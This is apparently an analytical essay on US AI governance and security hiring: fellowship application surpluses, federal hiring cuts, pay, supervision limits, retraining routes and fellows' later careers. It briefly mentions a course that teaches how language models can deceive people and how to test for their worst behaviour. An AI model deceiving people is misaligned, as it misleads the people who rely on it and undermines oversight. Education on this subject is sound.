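In the summer of 2026 the White House issued an executive order and a national security memorandum that gave federal agencies many new tasks in AI security. One task required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Horizon then launched its AI Rapid Response Fellowship to address what it called an urgent shortage of government staff with the right expertise.

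In its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon wrote that some agencies with important roles had at most a handful of full-time staff working on AI, so one more expert could noticeably increase what an office could do. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the order, had a few dozen staff and had just lost some of those who worked on AI. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in a year.

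These examples show that offices had too few people for their new duties, but not that they had advertised posts and failed to fill them. Six months earlier the Treasury had hardly been involved in AI policy, so it had little reason to employ specialists in it. CISA was short of staff mainly because so many people had left while it was gaining work. Horizon could relieve such a shortage even if qualified people were plentiful, because it provides money for salaries as well as candidates.

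The fellowship placed people in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. It had one track for people with roughly two to six or more years of relevant experience and a senior track for those with 10 to 15 or more. Applicants had to be US citizens, and Horizon preferred those with a current or past security clearance. Nearly all the posts were in Washington. Applications closed on 22 July 2026, less than three weeks after Ogar published the call. Selection consisted of interviews, a short work test and references.

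Horizon planned for some fellows to be deeply technical and others more focused on policy, and did not insist that each person have every skill. It also told potential applicants that it needed people who knew AI and could quickly learn cybersecurity just as much as people who already knew both. Perhaps Horizon expected to find too few people with every skill. It may also have wanted to encourage applications, since good candidates often rule themselves out, as it warns in the advertisement for its regular fellowship.

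According to Binghamton University, Horizon also added a senior level to its regular fellowship for 2027, typically for people with at least 12 years of full-time experience, who may lead projects or advise senior officials. This suggests that Horizon's main aim is not to place more junior staff in government.

No figures on applicants or placements for the rapid-response programme seem to be public yet. They would help show why the offices struggled to recruit. If Horizon received hundreds of strong applications within three weeks at these salaries, the offices' main problem was probably money or hiring procedure. If it had to leave places empty, people with the right knowledge are scarce, at least among citizens who can start quickly.

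### Pay, prestige and working conditions

Government salaries for technical staff are not always low. The figures below cover jobs in or close to policy and technologist jobs in federal agencies.

| Post | Date of figure | Annual salary | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Force | December 2025 | about $130,000–195,000 | Mostly early career |
| Horizon, rapid response | July 2026 | $170,000–200,000 or more | Typically two to six years or more |
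| Horizon, rapid response, senior | July 2026 | from $250,000 | Typically 10 to 15 years or more |
| Mozilla, AI policy manager | December 2026 | $116,000–183,000 | Five to seven years |

An early-career engineer in the Tech Force can therefore earn slightly more than an experienced policy manager at Mozilla, a technology company. This comparison makes government pay look more competitive than it is for engineers, because Mozilla's post requires no engineering. Model testers can instead work for AI companies, which pay much of their compensation in shares. Kratsios said that such people could easily earn more. He gave no figures, but he had less reason than any other official to exaggerate the government's weakness as an employer.

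Horizon's salaries suggest that federal pay becomes a problem when the government recruits experienced people. Horizon's fellows work in the same kinds of offices as federal employees, yet its senior track starts $55,000 above the top of the Tech Force range. Horizon evidently thought it needed to pay that much to get experienced people quickly. Thousands of early-career engineers applied to the Tech Force despite its lower pay.

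TechCongress placed five fewer people than it had hoped for 2026. Its stipend for senior fellows is $96,720 a year, well below the starting salary of an early-career Tech Force member. Lower pay is a plausible explanation for the shortfall, though not the only one. A federal hiring freeze cannot explain it, because TechCongress pays the fellows itself.

People want more than money from these jobs. Waterman, who said he could offer neither more money nor better benefits, tried to recruit cloud engineers by telling them that working at FedRAMP was "pretty damn cool". Kupor expects government experience to help Tech Force members when they return to industry, and about 30 companies have agreed to support the programme, in some cases by considering its alumni for jobs. Two years on a national project, with a good salary and a likely job afterwards, is attractive to a 25-year-old engineer but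 less so to a senior researcher who already has a reputation and would have to give up unvested shares.

Job security used to be one of the government's main advantages as an employer. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that the layoffs and turmoil of 2025 had "unequivocally" not hurt recruitment, and the response to the Tech Force partly supports him. But people who apply for a two-year post have already accepted that it will end. The cuts are more likely to deter someone considering a permanent career, and they fell hardest on newcomers. The share of federal employees with less than two years of service fell from 16.2% to 10.3% during 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (2026). Part of that drop came from a 55.6% fall in hiring from the year before.

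Short terms are also a problem for the agencies. A technologist may need several months to get a clearance and learn how an office works, and a two-year member then leaves just as they have become good at the job. LawAI proposes letting people who complete the Tech Force move into permanent federal posts without competing against the public, as former Peace Corps volunteers can. That would help agencies keep people with both technical skill and government experience, provided the agencies have permanent posts to offer.

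## Why policy generalists outnumber the posts

GovAI already had 9,700 applications for about 36 places in 2024, before the United States froze federal hiring and closed one of its graduate schemes. A good explanation of the surplus therefore has to cover why competition was already high and why it has grown since.

Part of the growth came from the extra fellowship round that GovAI held in 2025. At the 2024 average per round, three rounds would have attracted 14,550 applications, so the extra round does not account for about 3,450 of the actual 18,000.

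Policy generalists probably make up a large share of the applicants, because these programmes accept them and most technical posts do not, but nobody has counted them.

### Open eligibility

Neither GovAI nor IAPS requires technical training or previous policy work. GovAI has no strict degree requirements for its Washington fellowship and welcomes promising undergraduates. IAPS looks mainly for good judgement, along with an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI. Few people think they lack good judgement, so asking for it deters hardly anyone, whereas asking for five years of software engineering would deter most potential applicants.

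A programme that requires no experience can also fill its places with people who have far more experience than Clara, the recent graduate. One IAPS fellow had spent more than two decades in national security and technology policy and had been a senior civilian official in the US Army. Another had a master's degree in computer science, had worked as an engineer at Intel and had already completed the MATS fellowship.

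The US Tech Force, which recruits technologists, had far fewer applications per place than GovAI. Its eligibility requirements may have kept applications down, but the two programmes differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much those requirements matter.

The best objection is that technical programmes also get many applicants for each place. In the summer 2026 round at MATS, the policy and strategy track had 26 applications per offer and the technical governance track had 19. If openness to generalists were the main cause, the difference would probably be larger. But MATS is mainly a technical fellowship, so many people like Clara may never have considered applying.

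### Free courses

BlueDot Impact describes its free course on AI strategy as the first step most people take in an AI safety career. A course like this can turn a general interest in AI into a serious intention to work on it. It is also much easier to expand than a fellowship, because each extra fellow needs a stipend and a supervisor.

Courses may also keep rejected applicants in the applicant pool. In the 2026 analysis of rejection letters, almost half recommended BlueDot and nearly all invited the applicant to try again. Someone who follows this advice takes a course and applies to the same programmes the next year. Some applicants had already taken every BlueDot course when they received the recommendation.

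BlueDot has an interest in presenting its course as the usual way into AI governance. Nobody seems to have published how many of its students apply for governance fellowships, or how many would have applied anyway. AI has also been in the news constantly, and five people interviewed for a 2026 study of career changers thought public discussion of AI risk was reaching professionals well outside the existing community. The courses might be meeting existing interest more than creating it.

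### International applicants

Remote fellowships like the one at IAPS have many times more possible applicants than an office job in Washington. Some of the people they attract will struggle to move into a permanent post, because most federal jobs require US citizenship. For example, a Brazilian graduate who completes a remote fellowship on American export controls may be unable to work for the agency that writes them.

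GovAI's Washington fellowship accepts only people with the right to work in the United States, while its London fellowship can sponsor short-term visas. Comparing the number of applications to each would be a fairly good test of how much eligibility matters, but GovAI's annual report gives only a combined total.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2025*, the organisation received over 800 applications and chose nine fellows from around the world. A year later it received more than 2,200 applications for ten places. International eligibility cannot easily explain this growth, because the number of eligible people can hardly have almost tripled in a year. The programme covers technology and democracy in general, so the cause was probably not specific to AI governance.

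### Closed routes into the US government

For almost half a century from 1977, Americans with postgraduate degrees could enter the federal government through the Presidential Management Fellows programme. It received 7,193 applications for its class of 2024 and selected 825 finalists, according to the PMF Program's *Current Finalists*. About half of its finalists usually found a federal job, so roughly 6% of applicants could expect to get one. That is about fifteen times GovAI's acceptance rate in the same year.

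In February 2025, President Trump ordered the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to end the Presidential Management Fellows programme (White House, *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy*, 2025). OPM cancelled the announcement of that year's finalists, so none of the people who had already applied got a place. OPM's final rule, *Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025), took effect in August, when fewer than 650 fellows remained. They had to move into regular federal jobs on a shortened timetable or leave.

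OPM argued that the government no longer needed a separate scheme for people with advanced degrees, because agencies could hire them through other programmes for interns, fellows and graduates. But most of those routes were barely open in 2025. The president extended the hiring freeze in July, and until 15 October agencies could not fill vacant civilian posts or create new ones unless an exception applied, according to the White House's *Ensuring Accountability and Prioritizing Public Safety in Federal Hiring* (2025). The White House's *Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (2025) then introduced new hiring controls and listed national security, immigration enforcement and public safety among the president's hiring priorities.

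As federal hiring fell by more than half in 2025, the share of the workforce under 35 dropped from 18% to 16.8%, according to Pew Research Center. Because the whole workforce also shrank, the number of employees under 35 fell by about 68,000, or 16%. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, found that the share of employees under 30 also fell. It blamed the hiring freeze and the mass firing of employees still on probation, according to Nextgov's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing plans* (2026).

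The cuts also put experienced people on the job market. The US Agency for International Development, an obvious employer for international relations graduates, went from almost 4,900 staff to 370. The State Department lost 19% of its staff, and the government as a whole had 6,608 fewer general attorneys. Presumably some of these people have applied for AI governance posts. The study of career changers offers slight support for this, since the same five interviewees said job losses in government, nonprofits and large technology companies had left experienced people looking for work with a social purpose.

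The effect of these changes on the number of applicants for AI governance fellowships is much less certain. GovAI's acceptance rate was slightly lower in 2024, before any of the changes, than in 2025. The closures could account for some of the 3,450 additional applications. If a fifth of the people who applied to the Presidential Management Fellows programme in 2024 had applied to GovAI in 2025, they would have contributed about 1,400. But that share is a guess, and some of those people could already have been applying to both programmes.

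The cuts may also have driven people away from policy altogether. Chang (2025), in *As Trump Closes in on Public Service Jobs, Young Workers Look Elsewhere*, reported that some students and recent graduates were reconsidering careers in public service. If enough of them chose banking or medicine instead, the cuts would have left fewer people competing for policy posts.

Another explanation is that graduates were struggling to find work of any kind. Unemployment among US graduates aged 22 to 27 rose from 4.2% in mid-2023 to 5.6% at the end of 2025, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that Fortune (2026) reported. This could also help explain why applications to Tech Policy Press grew so fast. The federal government also offered few entry-level jobs long before the freeze. OPM reports that about 7% of federal employees are under 30, compared with about 22% of workers elsewhere.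 The government has since begun building a network for people early in their careers, which may make federal jobs somewhat easier for them to get.

### Limits on money and supervision

A fellowship receives no money from its applicants and has to pay the people it accepts, so more applications don't fund more places. GovAI depends on donors such as Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. One guess, in a 2026 review of the field, is that Coefficient Giving alone provides well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. A few decisions by one funder can therefore determine how many places exist.

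GovAI would have to reject nearly all its applicants even with a much larger budget. It spent $11.9 million in total in 2025. Accepting 5% of that year's applicants would have meant 900 fellows. At $21,000 each, the stipend for its next three-month Washington fellowship, their stipends alone would have cost $18.9 million.

Money also limits the jobs that come after a fellowship. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025, while GovAI hosted about 80 fellows. It has expanded its operations team so it can add up to 30 staff over the coming years and support more than 100 fellows. Most fellows will therefore need to find work elsewhere, but only 6% of the open roles in the *AIS Hiring Snapshot* were accessible to people early in their careers. More than half of the most recent IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by four to twelve weeks, possibly because their projects merited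 more time or because they didn't yet have a job to go to.

Funding can grow, however, and create more places without necessarily making them easier to get. GovAI's spending almost doubled in 2025 and its number of fellows more than doubled, but its acceptance rate barely changed.

Supervision is harder to expand. Every GovAI fellow meets weekly with a supervisor. The institute had about 27 fellows in each 2025 round and a research team of at most 17, so it relies partly on outside supervisors. If each supervisor took one fellow, admitting 900 fellows a year would require about 300 supervisors per round.

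MATS Research found that even organisations with money to spend were limited in how many junior researchers they could take on, because an experienced researcher can guide only a few before the quality of the mentoring suffers. Many of these employers hired only people who needed almost no supervision, which leaves fewer junior people gaining the experience to supervise others later.

An invented example shows how this slows growth. Suppose that each experienced researcher can supervise two juniors, and that a junior needs four years to become a supervisor. One supervisor then becomes three after four years, if nobody leaves. This is equivalent to growth of

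3^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 32%

a year. Applications per GovAI round rose by about 24% in 2025, so supervision could just about keep up. But it would take many years to absorb a queue that already has more than 200 applications per place. Any researchers who left the field would slow it further.

The evidence on supervision comes mostly from technical research. Some large organisations told MATS Research that internal limits on headcount, not a lack of mentors, had stopped them growing. GovAI's rapid expansion suggests that a well-connected institute can find more supervisors when it has the money. Former officials could supervise much policy work even if they had never worked on AI.

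### AI and junior policy work

AI systems can now do much of the searching, summarising and drafting that organisations used to give junior staff. If one analyst with an AI system can do the work of two, a think tank might not replace an analyst who leaves.

The closest experimental evidence in the governance field is a randomised trial in which a GovAI researcher took part. The trial tested two kinds of AI tool on legal work, and productivity rose by 34% to 140% on most tasks. At those rates, staff could do the same work in 75% to 42% of the time. An office with four junior analysts and a fixed amount of drafting could manage with three, or even two.

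However, few policy organisations have a fixed amount of work. An organisation that drafts twice as fast could comment on twice as many bills. Analysts also spend time persuading officials, and organisations hire some junior people mainly to develop them into senior staff. The trial measured performance on tasks, so it cannot show what an employer did with the time saved.

There is no good direct evidence that AI has reduced junior policy hiring. None of the employers in the main surveys of the field reported cutting a junior policy post because AI could do the work. GovAI increased both its staff and its fellowship places in 2025. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, because experienced engineers were much better at spotting badly designed AI-written code. They expected more demand in governance for people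 who could turn technical work into action. These interviews took place in late 2025, and AI models have improved considerably since, so employers may have changed their plans without saying so publicly.

AI may already be affecting the number of applications more than the number of jobs. Recruiters in the study of career changers described AI-written applications as a growing problem, and one had interviewed people who could not talk about the experience on their CVs. If an application takes an hour instead of four, the same person can send four times as many in the same time. This would fit the rapid growth in applications at both GovAI and Tech Policy Press, but no programme has published an estimate of how many of its applications AI wrote.

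### Why pay does not shorten the queue

Fellowship programmes fix their stipends before they know how many people will apply. IAPS pays $18,000 for three months, or $24,000 for senior fellows. In an ordinary market, an employer with more than 200 applicants for each job could lower the pay, and some applicants would lose interest.

The Harris–Todaro model is a standard explanation for queues of this kind. Economists developed it to explain why people move from farms to cities with high unemployment. In the model, only some migrants get a well-paid city job, and people keep moving until the poor odds cancel out the higher pay.

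The same reasoning works with Pivotal's calculator for prospective applicants. If a place is worth *V* to each applicant and applying costs *c*, people have a reason to keep applying until the number of applications per place reaches

*n* = *V* / *c*

The undergraduate in Pivotal's example valued a place at a net £12,500, and applying cost her a net £70, so applying would break even at about 179 applications per place. GovAI had between 222 and 243 applications per place in 2025. The similarity is partly luck, since the example describes an imaginary student and a different fellowship, but it shows that applying in such large numbers need not be irrational.

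In the example, the student values contacts and other benefits at £8,000, more than the £7,500 stipend. Abolishing the stipend would reduce the value of a place to £5,000 and the queue to 71 people per place. To cut the queue to 20 people per place, the programme would have to charge each fellow £3,600, which would reduce the value of a place to £1,400.

The value of these benefits is unknown, but employers' behaviour suggests it is high. The hiring managers MATS Research interviewed gave more weight to a trusted colleague's recommendation than to credentials, interviews or even publications. A fellowship is one of the few ways a newcomer can get such a recommendation. Many applicants would also want the work for its own sake, even if it paid badly.

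The formula could also explain GovAI's steady acceptance rate. The number of places does not affect *n*, so doubling the places should roughly double the applications. This is close to what happened between 2024 and 2025, although one year at one institute is weak evidence.

Real applicants do not calculate this precisely, and many have no idea what their chances are. Programmes also encourage them to give the odds less weight. Pivotal, for example, tells readers that its acceptance rate should not be the main factor in deciding whether to apply. Low pay would be a poor way to reduce applications, because it would mostly discourage people without savings. GovAI offers to make arrangements for applicants who could not otherwise afford to take part.

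### Which causes have the best evidence

The evidence that these causes exist is stronger than the evidence that they add to the surplus. For example, OPM's records confirm that a large graduate scheme closed, but they don't include where its applicants went. The table ranks the causes by how well the evidence links them to the surplus, strongest first.

| Cause | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
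| Limited money for places | Stipends for 5% of GovAI's applicants would exceed its whole budget | Spending doubled without shortening the queue |
| Fixed stipends and a valuable credential | Published stipends; managers' reliance on trusted references | The value to applicants is a guess |
| Few supervisors | MATS Research's interviews | Mostly about technical research |
| Open eligibility | Published entry rules; far fewer applications per place at the Tech Force | Technical programmes have long queues too |
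| Closed federal routes | Official hiring records | The queue was already long in 2024 |
| International eligibility | Published entry rules | No separate count of foreign applicants |
| Free courses | BlueDot's account; rejection letters | No count of students who later apply |
| AI replacing junior policy staff | A trial on legal tasks | No policy employer in the main surveys reports it |

The effects of free courses and international eligibility are plausible but unmeasured. The idea that AI has already reduced junior policy hiring is still conjecture. Programmes could settle some of these questions by asking applicants where they live, which courses they have taken and where else they have applied, and publishing the totals.

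### Why the surplus leaves technical posts empty

Labour economists call it "mismatch" when vacancies and unsuccessful applicants exist side by side because the applicants lack the right skills or cannot take the jobs. Even a large pool of applicants can include almost no one able to fill a vacancy.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to an agency for technical policy posts. Of these, 20% have the necessary technical depth and 30% have the necessary policy skill. If the two are independent, the number with both is

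1,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 60

Half of these are ineligible because they lack the right citizenship or cannot get a clearance, which leaves 30. One in five of those accepts the salary, so the agency can hire six people.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If only 10% of the technical applicants have policy skill, instead of 30%, the agency can hire two people.

| Technical applicants who also have policy skill | Have both | Eligible | Accept the pay |
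|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| 30% (independent) | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 2% | 4 | 2 | 0 or 1 |

Each row has the same 200 people with technical depth and the same 300 with policy skill. An agency that counted the two skills separately would think it had plenty of both.

MATS Research's interviews suggest that the true overlap is smaller than in the independent case, because many technically strong candidates did not know how government institutions work. But engineers who apply for policy jobs are probably more interested in policy than most engineers. People with both skills tend to have better offers elsewhere. If only one in ten accepted the salary, the agency would hire three people in the independent case instead of six.

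If another 1,000 people applied, all of them like Clara, the agency would have twice as many applications to read but could still hire only six people. If it instead raised the salary enough for two in five to accept, it could hire twelve from the original thousand.

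## How applicants retool, and whether it works

In the invented example of an agency with a thousand applicants, only 60 had both technical depth and policy skill, and the agency could hire six of them. Raising pay would help it hire more, as would retraining applicants. Another 240 had policy skill but no technical depth. If one in ten of them acquired it, 84 would have both, and the agency could hire about eight without raising pay.

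Whether one in ten is realistic depends on how much technical skill the job requires. Short courses that teach people to follow a technical briefing are easy to find, but learning to question an expert or do original technical analysis takes far longer.

### Introductory courses

BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is a free online course of about 40 hours, which students complete in six days or six weeks. Each of its six units has four to five hours of readings and exercises and a two-hour live discussion in a small group. The course requires no technical qualification. Most of its examples are American, with some from Britain, the European Union and China. It does not cover corporate compliance or include a research placement.

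Universities sell similar courses. LSE's *AI Law, Policy and Governance* runs for six weeks at six to eight hours a week, so it takes about as long as BlueDot's. UCLA Extension's *AI Governance, Risk, Policy and Ethics* lasts at least 11 weeks and costs $1,245 or more. Its students learn to audit an AI system and propose safeguards.

These courses can teach someone to follow a technical briefing. After 40 hours, a student should know what a limit on training computation is and why people disagree about it, but would probably not notice that a company had counted a model's refusals as failures. Clara, the fictional graduate who wrote her dissertation on the AI Act, might learn less from a governance course than Anil, the fictional engineer, would have if he had taken one before joining his agency. BlueDot aims its governance course partly at engineers who want to explore policy.

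A certificate also helps an applicant less as more people get one. BlueDot Impact reports that its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022 and that it had trained more than 10,000 people by 2026. Some of them studied biosecurity, but the total is still large compared with the few hundred fellowship places in AI governance each year.

### Technical study

BlueDot Impact's technical course takes 30 hours and requires a basic understanding of how companies train language models. A participant, richiem, writes in *Technical AI Safety* that it covers ways to train safer models, how to design tests for a model's worst behaviour, and how models can deceive people. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* says that policymakers need more technical advisers and that the course can prepare students for that role. Thirty hours is too little to prepare someone well for advising a regulator,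 but it would help a policy analyst ask better questions.

Students can then apply for a 30-hour project sprint, in which they make a small but original technical contribution to safety research or engineering, with weekly advice from an expert. BlueDot Impact requires applicants to have coding experience, so Clara would have to learn to program first.

The three BlueDot courses together take about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, but *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect study and job hunting to take about a year. A year of full-time study is roughly 1,600 hours, and someone starting without mathematics or programming could easily need more.

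A computing degree costs more but provides structure and a credential that employers outside AI governance recognise. In Britain, a master's course for graduates of other subjects usually takes a year. It would probably prepare Clara to question an expert if she also practised on real test results. Learning to do original analysis often takes longer. Sumaya Nur Adan, who wrote about the international network of AI safety institutes as a fellow at IAPS, went on to a doctorate in computer science at Oxford.

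Applicants who spend a year studying computing give up a year they could have spent on a policy degree. 80,000 Hours considers policy master's degrees particularly useful in Washington, along with law degrees and relevant doctorates. The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. In *What type of Master's is best for AI policy work?*, a graduate who studied public policy at King's College London and then joined the UK civil service reports that the same job was available without the degree. The graduate probably entered one pay grade higher after taking the course, partly because of experience gained during it and partly because there was more time to apply.

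In *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, Brundage writes that no formal credential would assure him that someone would add value. He was hiring for an industry team whose members had studied political science, law, economics and philosophy as well as computer science.

### Specialising in one subject

Someone who cannot spend a year on general technical study can learn one subject well instead. Emmy Ly, a security engineer who moved into technology policy, recommends this in an article for TechCongress (2025). She advises engineers to choose an area narrow enough to act on but broad enough to stay relevant, set aside weekly time to read about it, and start writing before they feel ready. She also went to panels on Capitol Hill and found that nearly everyone she contacted was willing to talk.

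Ly's advice is for engineers, but specialising could help policy generalists even more, because they would have less technical material to learn. Suppose Clara decides to work on chip exports. She needs to know which performance measures the rules use, how chips reach buyers through resellers, and why a slow reply reveals little about a chip's location. She can skip most of what BlueDot teaches about deceptive models. After several months she might be able to question an expert on export controls and still be a beginner in everything else.

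Security is harder to learn this way, because judging an attack takes practice at attacking or defending real systems. Technical standards may suit a lawyer better, since much of the work is agreeing on precise wording. Someone still has to check that engineers can measure what the standard requires.

Specialists in chips often have formal technical training, as the backgrounds of IAPS's staff and mentors show. Its research lead for compute policy, who is known for work on verifying chips' locations, has degrees in computer science and data science, and a mentor on verification has a master's in computer science. These are only two people, and both are senior, but their careers suggest that interest and reading alone rarely make someone a leading expert on hardware.

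Specialising also makes applicants depend on demand for one subject. A narrow focus makes Clara more attractive to the few employers who work on that subject and less attractive to the rest, and a change in export policy could leave her with knowledge that nobody wants. Ly thinks early focus gives people a base for adding other subjects later. BlueDot Impact goes further and advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from the jobs available. That advice is reasonable for someone with savings but riskier for someone who needs a salary within six months.

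### Policy engagement, communications and operations

Some applicants give up on research posts and seek work that requires other skills. GovAI's applied track lasts three months in London and pays £12,000. Fellows have organised a series of events, planned an organisation's publicity, and built software to automate its routine work. According to GovAI, selection involves a written application, an automated reasoning test of about 20 minutes, a paid work test, and an interview with reference checks.

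The applied track at IAPS also lasts three months and pays the same stipend as its research track. It places fellows with a supervisor whose projects change with events. Past fellows have run policy workshops, helped to assess grant applications and worked on memos. IAPS expects no technical expertise and thinks the track suits people who want to build on experience in government, operations or events to gain experience in AI policy.

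The *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* (2026) is a part-time programme that runs from September to February. Each fellow meets decision-makers and builds coalitions to try to get one policy proposal adopted. The advertisement describes the programme as entry-level.

Horizon's AI Policy Career Accelerator is for people who do not yet have a placement. It runs remotely for nine months, with up to five hours a week of optional training in the first four to six weeks and typically under two hours a week after that. Participants get a mentor, help with applications, and introductions to hiring managers. The program has no minimum education or work experience requirements, but most participants need permission to work in the United States. Horizon will consider requests for up to $100,000 each to cover courses, a move to Washington, or an unpaid policy job, according to La Follette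 School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026).

The money may matter more than the training. If Clara received enough to live on for a year, she could take an unpaid congressional internship or study machine learning full-time. Without such funding, only people with savings can do either. BlueDot Impact says it also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave their jobs to enter the field. Neither organisation states how many applicants receive the larger sums.

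None of the applied programmes aims to teach more technical skill than a person needs to follow a briefing, though a fellow could learn more from a particular project. The programmes give people recent work in AI governance and someone who can vouch for it. That reference may help applicants more than the curriculum does, since BlueDot Impact describes the usual way into operations jobs as largely informal.

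### A certificate for corporate work

The IAPP, a professional association that began in data privacy, offers the AI Governance Professional certificate (AIGP) for people who keep companies' use of AI lawful and safe. The exam consists of 100 multiple-choice questions on the laws and standards that apply to AI, and on how organisations should develop, buy and monitor AI systems. The IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study in its *AIGP Study Guide* (2026).

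The AIGP exam has no prerequisites, according to IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook*. IAPP's *AIGP Exam* lists the price as $799, or $649 for members. Membership costs $295 a year, so joining just to take the exam once doesn't save money. Certificate holders must also complete continuing education, and non-members pay $250 to renew after two years.

One sample question is about what makes an AI system explainable, and the correct answer is that people can understand it. Another is about which measurements a company should track after deploying a model. Someone who passes can follow a discussion of compliance and knows what an impact assessment is for, but has not shown that they could judge whether a company properly tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

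The certificate would therefore add little to an application to GovAI. It better suits jobs like the one the recruiter describes in The Legal 500, at a technology company that wanted people to check its own uses of AI. Clara might find more openings in that market than in think tanks, but the work would be quite different.

| Route | Time | Cost or pay | Entry requirement | Technical level it can produce |
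|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, governance | 40 hours | Free | None formal | Following a briefing |
| BlueDot Impact, technical | 30 hours | Free | Basic knowledge of how companies train language models | Following a briefing, with some ability to question an expert |
| BlueDot Impact, project sprint | 30 hours | Free | Coding experience | A first piece of original analysis |
| Full-time technical study | About a year or more | Living costs, and any tuition | Varies | Questioning an expert, and original analysis for some |
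| Specialising alone | Several months or more | Living costs | None | Questioning an expert in one subject |
| Horizon, career accelerator | Nine months, a few hours a week | Free, with possible funding | Usually permission to work in the US | Depends on any courses it funds |
| GovAI, applied track | Three months | Pays £12,000 | None formal | Following a briefing |
| IAPS, applied track | Three months | Pays $18,000 or $24,000 | No technical expertise | Following a briefing |
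| AIGP certificate | At least 30 hours | $649–799 | None | Following a briefing on compliance |

### The advice in rejection letters

Most applicants first receive advice on retooling when a programme turns them down. For the 2026 analysis of rejection letters, the author collected many that they and their colleagues had received, and used the AI model Claude to find common features. Applicants were told to reapply or take a BlueDot course, and were often advised to publish work such as blog posts, research or code. A few letters contained almost no advice.

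Applying again makes sense for applicants who narrowly missed out, because selection is imprecise near the cut-off. But it wastes the time of someone who chose the wrong track. For example, an event organiser who keeps applying for technical research fellowships will probably keep being rejected.

The usefulness of advice to take a BlueDot course depends even more on who receives it. An engineer who became interested in AI policy last month could learn a lot in 40 hours. An applicant who has already completed every BlueDot course gains nothing from the advice and still does not know why the application failed. Even for people who have not taken the course, the advantage shrinks if everyone follows the advice, because rejected applicants who all complete it before the next round may know more but their ranking will barely change.

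Publishing helps people whose work employers would not otherwise see. A selection panel can judge how Clara thinks from her analysis of an export rule, but not from her degree certificate. Publishing is less useful to someone who runs payrolls, as a web designer who was trying to enter the field objects in *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026). A reader who wanted to hire such people agreed, and thought applicants should instead show success at the job they want. The reader added that writing about recruitment might be one of the better ways to prove skill in recruiting, since outsiders rarely see a recruiter's work.

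Some organisations send more specific letters. ML4Good, which runs introductory training in AI safety, has seven versions for different kinds of applicant, including people who are overqualified and people who chose the wrong track. One applicant who reached the third stage at MATS received long comments on a work test, though a language model generated much of the text. Comments like these could tell Clara whether she needs more statistics, clearer writing or a different kind of job, and could keep her from spending a year fixing the wrong weakness.

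### Where fellows go next

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay studied 647 public profiles of current and former fellows from nine AI safety and governance programmes. He found that 72 (11.1%) took another fellowship afterwards and 80 had done one before. He considers this inefficient because the nine programmes are meant to lead to jobs and none is much more senior than most of the others.

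| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The true share of fellows who go on to another fellowship is probably above 11.1%, because current fellows have not had time to start another and people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. Doing more than one is not necessarily wasteful. One reader of the findings pointed out that if a fellowship is a way to fund and mentor people while they change careers, some will need three months and others six.

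People often moved between governance programmes. Clay found 13 people who had been at both GovAI and ERA, and nine who had been at both GovAI and IAPS. For some people, then, retooling means moving from one temporary post to another.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, a figure he describes as a rough indication. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract information and deciding who counted by his own judgement, without a formal definition. Several readers were surprised that it was so high.

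The profiles themselves may push the estimate up. Clay included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, at most about half of all alumni by his estimate. Someone who has left for banking has less reason to mention a fellowship in AI safety than someone who wants a job in the field. If the profiles cover exactly half of the alumni and *r* is the share of the other half still in the field, the overall share is

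0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × *r*

The overall share who stayed would be 65% if half of the missing people stayed and 50% if only a fifth did. GovAI's own figure, about 60% in longer-term AI governance roles a year later, is lower than Clay's 80%, but it leaves out people who moved into other AI safety work or temporary posts.

Even an accurate count would not show what the fellowships achieved, because Clay had no comparison group for estimating how many fellows would have found work in the field anyway. He says this is the question fellowship leaders most want answered.

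MATS could provide a reasonable comparison by tracking the 126 people who received offers in summer 2026 and the 63 on its waiting list. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second were working in the field two years later, the difference of 20 percentage points would have a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 126 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 63) ≈ 7 points

A gap of that size would be hard to explain by chance, though chance could explain a gap of ten points. The comparison would be far more informative than counting alumni, but still imperfect. Mentors presumably preferred the people who received offers, some people on the waiting list may have been admitted later, and others probably went to fellowships elsewhere.

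### What courses and advisers report

BlueDot Impact admitted 342 people to a course on AI alignment in 2022, when 18 of them were already working on AI safety. By early 2024 the number had risen to 123, according to its *2022 AI alignment course impact*. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied, and the other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot believes that most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course.

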